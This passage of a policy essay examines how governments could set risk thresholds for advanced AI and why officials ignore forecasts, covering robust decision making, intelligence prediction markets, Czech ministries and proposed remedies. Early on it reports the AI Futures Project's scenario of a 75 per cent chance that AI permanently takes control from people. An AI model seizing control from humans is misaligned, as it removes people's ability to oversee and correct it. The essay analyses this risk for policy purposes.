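*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone. The appropriate levels remained unclear. Abaluck says a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but leaves the actual threshold for others to work out.

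The AI Futures Project does give a number, as an example. It supposes that going from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that AI permanently takes control from people. It thinks regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly a 1 per cent risk per company per month:

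1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 0.42

The exponent is three companies times 18 months. The group itself calls this limit enormously high compared with aviation's. A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer development takes. If regulation extended development from 18 months to 30 and every company still used its full monthly allowance, the total risk would be 60 per cent. A law with a monthly limit should therefore also limit the total risk.

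A government might also be unable to keep such a promise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a country that wants to keep to a monthly risk limit close to this one but can delay by only a year before a rival catches up. Development can then take at most 30 months. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. A company that used all its computing power for that research would still need about 17 months to meet the limit. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need about 34 months, and the government would have to break either the risk limit or the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

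Several thresholds would work better than one, because cheap actions are worth taking at much lower probabilities. Suppose an extra round of outside testing costs $10 million and removes 5 per cent of the risk of the $500 billion disaster. By the earlier rule, the testing is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 0.04 per cent. The forecasters who said 0.1 and 5 per cent would disagree about the delay, but both could support the tests.

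### Robust decision making

Officials who don't trust any of the probabilities can use robust decision making, RAND's method for finding policies that do acceptably well in most futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan, find the conditions in which it fails, and then look for changes that would make it fail less often.

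Lempert and colleagues tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan in 200 possible futures and found it too expensive in about 120 of them. This happened when rainfall declined and, at the same time, less of the rain reached underground reserves and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The analysts then added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a preset size. With these reviews, the plan was too expensive in about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose a version with some extra early measures, which was too expensive in 25.

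The five-year review is a kind of forecast trigger, since it depends on projected supply and demand. But the agency could see that the review was worth having without knowing the probability of a drier climate in 2030.

Another RAND study examined whether the US government's support for terrorism insurance saved taxpayers money. Two government bodies had concluded that it didn't, partly because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions across thousands of simulations. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover, and the programme saved money under most combinations of them. Congress renewed the programme. The insurance example shows how one unexamined prediction can reverse a conclusion, though RAND is reporting on its own method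 in both cases.

One way to choose a robust policy is to compare regrets. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. In the example of the $500 billion disaster, the government might be able to choose only one of two measures. It could impose the $2 billion delay or require stronger filters, which cost $0.4 billion and remove 40 per cent of the risk. The table shows average net savings, in billions of dollars.

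| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Delay | −1.75 | 10.5 | 1.75 |
| Stronger filters | −0.2 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

The filters are nearly as good as the best policy at each probability, though they are not the best at either. A government that wanted to keep its largest possible regret small would choose them without deciding which forecaster was right.

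*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same criterion to climate policy, ranking policies by their largest regret across 100 versions of the models that link the economy and the climate. In the table, a stricter rule that considered only the worst case would favour the delay, which does best if the risk is 5 per cent. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) argues that such rules are often too conservative.

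Both rules still depend on which futures the analysts include. Adding a forecaster who puts the risk at 20 per cent raises the largest regret from choosing the filters to $8.4 billion and makes the delay the better choice. Analysts who leave out an extreme forecast are therefore judging it too unlikely to matter. RAND also had a working model of the region's water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI policies affect the chance of a catastrophe.

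Some AI policy proposals use the same reasoning without the simulations. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to calls for slower AI development with measures they think governments are unlikely to regret. A government could adopt policies like these now and keep a forecast trigger for more burdensome ones, such as a long delay, on which credible forecasters still disagree.

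## Why decision-makers ignore forecasts, and proposed remedies

Officials can read a forecast and carry on as before, or not read it at all. A forecast trigger would force somebody to act on the forecast. The forecasting tournaments of the 2010s tested only whether forecasts were accurate, though reformers tend to assume that better forecasts lead to better decisions.

A forecast can fail to influence a decision at several stages. Suppose an agency commissions 100 forecasts. Half arrive before the decision is made, and 40 per cent of those still contain a number when they reach the decision-maker. One in ten of those numbers differs enough from what the decision-maker believed to justify another choice, and in half of those cases the decision-maker is free and willing to make it. The 100 forecasts therefore change one decision (100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1). More accurate forecasts would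 mainly improve that one decision, while keeping the number in twice as many memos would change a second one.

### What intelligence officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2021 and 2022 who had first-hand knowledge of the American intelligence agencies' classified prediction market or the ACE tournament. Their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Adviser. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. That is at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to use forecasts from a prediction poll in a finished report.

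The researchers sorted the interviewees' explanations into five barriers:

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Using the forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office had the job of getting them used |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers did not see how a probability would help them choose |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and readers did not know how accurate the forecasts had been |
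| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to learn a new platform |
| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

The counts for the first and third barriers differ by only three interviewees, so their order means very little. The researchers also counted an answer under a barrier if any one of them thought it was related. Most interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts, and all of them already knew about the platforms, so they may have been friendlier to forecasting than the average analyst. They could also only report what they thought had gone wrong, and they may have been mistaken.

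The low figure for opacity is probably misleading, because the main question was how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which prompts answers about budgets and sponsors. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who was in the crowd. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it.

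Some individual remarks are more revealing than the percentages. A former analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without real jobs. Another interviewee thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded their mistakes. A third argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 per cent chance of happening. This is often true, since a better forecast is worth having only when the decision is close.

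The founder of Cultivate Labs, which supplied the software for INFER and for RAND's platform, reports a similar pattern among the company's more than 150 clients. By the founder's account, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior managers did not use the results, and none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. A software supplier has a reason to blame its customers, but the account fits the interviews well.

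### Inside a British ministry

James Newport was a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, where he led a team working on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. He now runs the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for governments and other organisations. In 2026 he shared second place in a competition for essays on how forecasting could improve decisions, according to Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. (Manifund is a platform for charitable grants.)

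Newport says senior officials and the minister's private office (the minister's own staff) check every piece of advice before the minister sees it. He expects them to send back a raw percentage as too technical. If it does get through, the minister may not know what to do with it. Newport says he worked with some ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

Officials lose information when they replace a numerical probability with a word. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to match the vague expressions analysts normally use made them consistently less accurate.

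Newport also complains that forecasters answer questions nobody in government asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who had built AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right question more than a probability. Finding the right question matters more as forecasts become easier to produce.

He also thinks forecasters care too much about small gains in accuracy. He sees more value in two people in the same room discovering that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart, because they can then find out why without a superforecaster.

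This is one person's experience, and Newport has an interest in the conclusion. He complains that donors funded platforms and research while he couldn't raise money for workshops that the British civil service's policy training team wanted. Still, an American interviewee who had never dealt with the Treasury described the market's forecasts similarly, as "interesting, but not immediately relevant".

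### How officials respond to numbers

Defenders of vague language fear that a probability such as "65 per cent" looks more scientific than it is and will make leaders too bold. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly senior American military officers. The officials read about invented operations, such as a hostage rescue, and said how strongly they supported them. Half of the officials, chosen at random, saw the chances in words, and the other half saw them in numbers.

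Giving the odds in numbers rather than words made one group of officials more cautious. Among the 199 who read about the hostage rescue, average support for it on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the other group, most differences were too small to rule out chance. The officials also tended to support operations with good odds and oppose those with bad ones, so they understood the figures well enough. Caution isn't always right, though, because a hostage rescue may fail if officials wait.

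A second experiment gave the defenders of vague language some support. When officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who picked from a list of phrases, especially among the least accurate officials.

Officials are overconfident whether they express uncertainty in numbers or in phrases. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials at four military colleges. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 57 per cent of the time. A random subset of officials used phrases instead, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 an official would get by answering 50 per cent to everything.

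These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about facts such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They don't show how well an official does after a month of work on a real decision. But the officials were even more overconfident on questions about the future. Officials like these would gain a lot from better forecasts, but their confidence gives them little reason to look for them.

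### How officials respond to evidence

Officials also give more weight to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which people read results from studies of development programmes. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid little attention to how uncertain the results were. Before seeing any results, policymakers were more optimistic about the programmes than researchers were, and more certain, though they said they knew less about them. A forecast that a minister's favourite policy will fail would therefore meet more resistance than a forecast that it will succeed.

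Evidence can fail to affect a decision even when a government has paid for it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 American cities had tested small changes to their letters and messages. The cities adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which versions they adopted. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) points out that cities adopted 25 per cent of the versions that had done worse than the original.

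Sometimes giving policymakers information is enough to change what they do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with municipal policymakers in Brazil. Mayors were willing to pay to learn what studies had found, and telling them about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and meet little opposition, and acting on a forecast that a popular AI model is too dangerous to release has none of those advantages.

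### Forecasters and ministries in the Czech Republic

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, made one of the most serious attempts to get ministries to use forecasts. Its first large tournament, funded by the state technology agency, produced a team of 60 good forecasters, according to its *Czech forecasting project summary*. It ran another with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023, and this time 16 public institutions and government departments supplied nearly all the questions.

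Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes how the organization's staff met officials several times to find out what they needed, and only then explained what a forecasting question looks like. The education ministry wanted to know about the demand for teachers, and the justice ministry asked about forensic experts. Forecasters discussed each topic for three weeks. The officials then got a written report and a follow-up meeting, and Czech Priorities sometimes drafted the emails that officials would use to forward the report.

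An average of 72 people forecast on each of the 54 questions. In its final account, Czech Priorities says that only about a quarter of even the promising contacts complete such a process. A few partners acted on the reports they received. One was redesigning the debt relief process under heavy lobbying, and another, the Slovak finance ministry, wanted to check its own judgement of how likely unusual economic outcomes were. Other partners said they had used the reports, but the organisers say they saw no evidence of it. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the partners who acted would have done the same anyway.

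The clearest success came before this tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Czech Priorities' forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would arrive. Widely circulated estimates were in the tens of thousands. Czech Priorities used its forecast to build scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 people for a joint study on integrating the refugees. Several ministries used the study to plan support for housing, schools and jobs. More than 430,000 refugees had arrived by the end of the year.

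The ministries needed a plan regardless of the forecast, and the forecast was part of a study that helped them make one. They received it as two scenarios rather than a probability, which suggests that officials can benefit from forecasting without first becoming comfortable with percentages.

Officials often asked about the distant future, so the programme's forecasts could not build a track record for years. The number of people forecasting each week also fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months, partly because policy questions took so much research. AI forecasters don't lose interest, so this may no longer be a problem. Attaching the experts' names to a forecast did little to increase the trust of the officials who had asked for it, but helped when those officials showed it to colleagues who had never heard of forecasting.

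### Should donors stop paying for forecasting?

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, entered the same competition as Newport with an essay arguing that donors should stop funding forecasting. He estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on it. For that much money, he thinks, somebody should be able to name important decisions that forecasts improved, just as other charities can point to malaria deaths they prevented. He compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose fans look for problems to use it on. Because forecasting is also an enjoyable game, its fans can easily mistake playing it for useful work.

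He anticipates the reply that donors should make some risky bets in the hope of a rare large success. He says a donor who follows that strategy also has to stop funding the bets that don't pay off.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on handling more capable models, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. Most of the details are confidential. One public example is the 2022 tournament on existential risk, whose participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years. This forecast helped inspire the foundation Open Philanthropy to fund harder tests.

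The chief executive also argued that the right comparison is with think tanks and research groups, whose influence is diffuse, but conceded that forecasting had achieved far less than hoped. The reply's main reasons for optimism were cheap AI forecasts and interest in probabilities among people in the AI industry.

Outsiders cannot check the confidential cases. The public example is real but a weak test, because Open Philanthropy was already enthusiastic about forecasting and already funding the institute. The comparison with think tanks is fair but sets a low standard, since few think tanks can show what their reports changed either.

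A forecast can also influence a decision without improving it. Another participant in the argument suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk might have made companies' safety policies worse. Someone who thinks those estimates were about right would expect the opposite. To show an improvement, the institute would need to establish what the companies had planned before they saw the forecasts and what happened afterward.

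An independent reviewer could settle part of this without revealing confidential details. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Eva Vivalt, the economist who co-founded the Social Science Prediction Platform, offered to describe cases privately to an outside observer. The reviewer could read the evidence and publish only the number of cases, how often the forecast arrived before the decision, and how often officials had written down a different plan beforehand. At present the institute shares its case studies mainly with its funders, who probably want to hear that their grants worked.

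Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large donor, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. Because of the closure, Manifund, which disagreed with Abramovitch, described his essay as "beating a dead horse". But forecasting grants may now have to compete with other ways of reducing AI risk, which is roughly the test Abramovitch wanted.

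Abramovitch is right that $100 million should have produced more visible results. The shortfall is a strong argument against another general-purpose platform but a weaker one against all forecasting, because officials can't benefit from accurate forecasts they never see. Donors who want to know whether forecasts aren't useful or just don't reach officials should fund experiments on how forecasts get used, which have received a tiny share of the money.

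### Starting from a decision

Decision-makers' lack of interest is easiest to address before anyone makes a forecast. The Federation of American Scientists has recommended that the officials who will make a decision help write the forecasting questions. The Czech programme suggests that this works only if the forecast feeds into work already under way. When officials picked a topic because it would be generally useful, they seldom used the forecast.

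Since officials may not know what to ask, the question-writer should start with the decision. A health ministry might be considering whether to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. The question-writer could ask what the ministry would do if it learned that 90 per cent of suppliers would screen voluntarily by next December, and what it would do if the figure were 40 per cent. If the answers are the same, the ministry doesn't need this forecast. If it would legislate only below 70 per cent, the question-writer should ask forecasters for the probability that fewer than 70 per cent will screen voluntarily by that date.

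If officials choose all of a forecasting body's questions, they can avoid the embarrassing ones. The body should therefore keep part of its budget for questions that no minister asked for, even though those forecasts will be the easiest to ignore.

Naming a recipient for each forecast would address a different barrier, which is that nobody has the job of using the forecasts. One American interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Each forecast could list the title of the official who will receive it, the decision it is for and the date of that decision. If the official changes jobs, their successor would take over the forecast.

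Many interviewees put more faith in a senior champion, preferably one who controls money. One thought that a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, would soon make other offices want the same attention. A champion can probably get results faster than a new procedure. But champions leave, and another interviewee said that only what the law requires survives. It would therefore make sense for reformers to use the champion to get the procedure adopted.

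### A duty to reply

Officials can't simply overlook a forecast if they have to respond to it in writing. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, and 60 per cent said yes. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality or resent the forecasts even more.

American transport policy has a similar rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, and may refuse if the reply gives reasons.

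A duty to reply could apply only when the forecast crosses a level the official named in advance, which would keep the burden small. The reply should include the official's own probability, so that somebody can later score both forecasts. Suppose forecasters give each of a set of events a 60 per cent chance and a department gives each 20 per cent. If 60 per cent of the events happen, the forecasters' average Brier score will be 0.24 and the department's 0.40, where lower is better. Scores from thirty such disagreements would be much better evidence of whom to trust than written explanations.

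A reply can also show that a minister accepts the forecast but disagrees about what to do. For example, a minister may accept a 60 per cent chance that most suppliers won't screen and still decide that the law would cost too much. That is a legitimate reason, and Parliament can challenge it.

Managers who don't want a record of their mistakes will probably resist this remedy more than any other. It would need a law or an order from someone senior. Publishing scores for whole departments rather than individuals might make it easier to accept.

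### Training

Training can reduce overconfidence and teach people the value of forecasts. In the 2025 study, a random subset of officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The improvement is impressive for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to every question. About nine-tenths of the gain came from giving less extreme answers, so the training mostly made officials more cautious rather than better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

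The study also found that officials, on average, overestimated the probability of the claim they were asked about. Some estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average probabilities added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. People seem to find it easier to imagine a claim being true than being false. Asking officials for the probabilities of several possible outcomes, including the failure of the preferred policy, makes this mistake less likely.

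Most proposals would train analysts. If Newport is right about clearance, training the senior officials and private secretaries who remove the numbers would be at least as useful. But training doesn't give anybody a reason to use a forecast. An analyst who knows how accurate crowd forecasts are will still leave them out if their manager dislikes them.

### Forecasts inside ordinary memos

To use a forecast on a separate website, a busy official has to do something new. The study of American cities suggests how much this matters. Cities were more than 50 percentage points more likely to adopt a change they had tested if it was to a letter they already sent every year than if the trial used a new letter, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports. They adopted only around 10 per cent of the new letters. Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same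 pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Nobody assigned the cities to old or new letters at random, so the two kinds of project may have differed in other ways.

In early 2026, the Swift Centre ran a competition to put forecasts into government-style advice. It published forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and jobs, and asked entrants to write advice to a named political leader on a four-page template. The format was meant to suit an official who can spend 15 minutes on a document and must advise on it within two days. The organisers received 29 entries and planned to take the best to the relevant decision-makers. The competition will have worked if one of those decision-makers does something different as a result.

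Czech officials objected to this remedy because including probabilities in only one chapter of a long document would look inconsistent. A standard template could solve this by giving every option in every submission a line for its chance of success and another for what happens if the government does nothing. A missing number would then stand out to a private office more than one that was included. The reasoning could go in an annex, since the Czech partners liked having three to ten pages of it for a handful of questions.

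Requiring officials to enter a probability on a form can also produce careless numbers. They might write 80 per cent next to whatever the minister already wants, so someone outside the department would have to score a sample of the forecasts each year.

### Testing whether forecasts help

A randomised trial could prove the original assumption that better forecasts lead to better decisions, which none of these remedies does. An agency would obtain forecasts for many similar decisions, show them to the decision-makers in a random half of cases, and keep them sealed in the other half. Vivalt said in the 2026 argument that she knew of no such trial but was working on one.

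A research agency that gives small grants and wants each project to reach a stated milestone within a year could test whether forecasts improve its funding decisions. AI forecasters could estimate every applicant's chance for a few dollars, and the agency could show the estimates to one group of officials but not another. If 60 per cent of funded projects normally reach their milestone, the agency would need about 1,470 funded projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. It would need about 150 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent. The agency should assign whole teams to one group or the other, because officials who see forecasts for some applications may judge other applications differently.

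None of the officials has forecasts at present, so withholding them from half would not take away anything that half already has. The agency could make an exception for a forecast that reveals an urgent danger.

Trials like this would address doubts about efficacy better than more Brier scores, because officials may care more about whether colleagues who had forecasts wasted less money than about a crowd's score of 0.10. Donors would find a disappointing result just as useful.

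The method doesn't work for one-off decisions, such as whether to allow the release of a particular AI model, because no agency will face 300 of them. The agency can still ask the official to write down what she intends to do, and why, before she reads the forecast. If she follows her original plan after every forecast for three years, the agency can stop buying forecasts.
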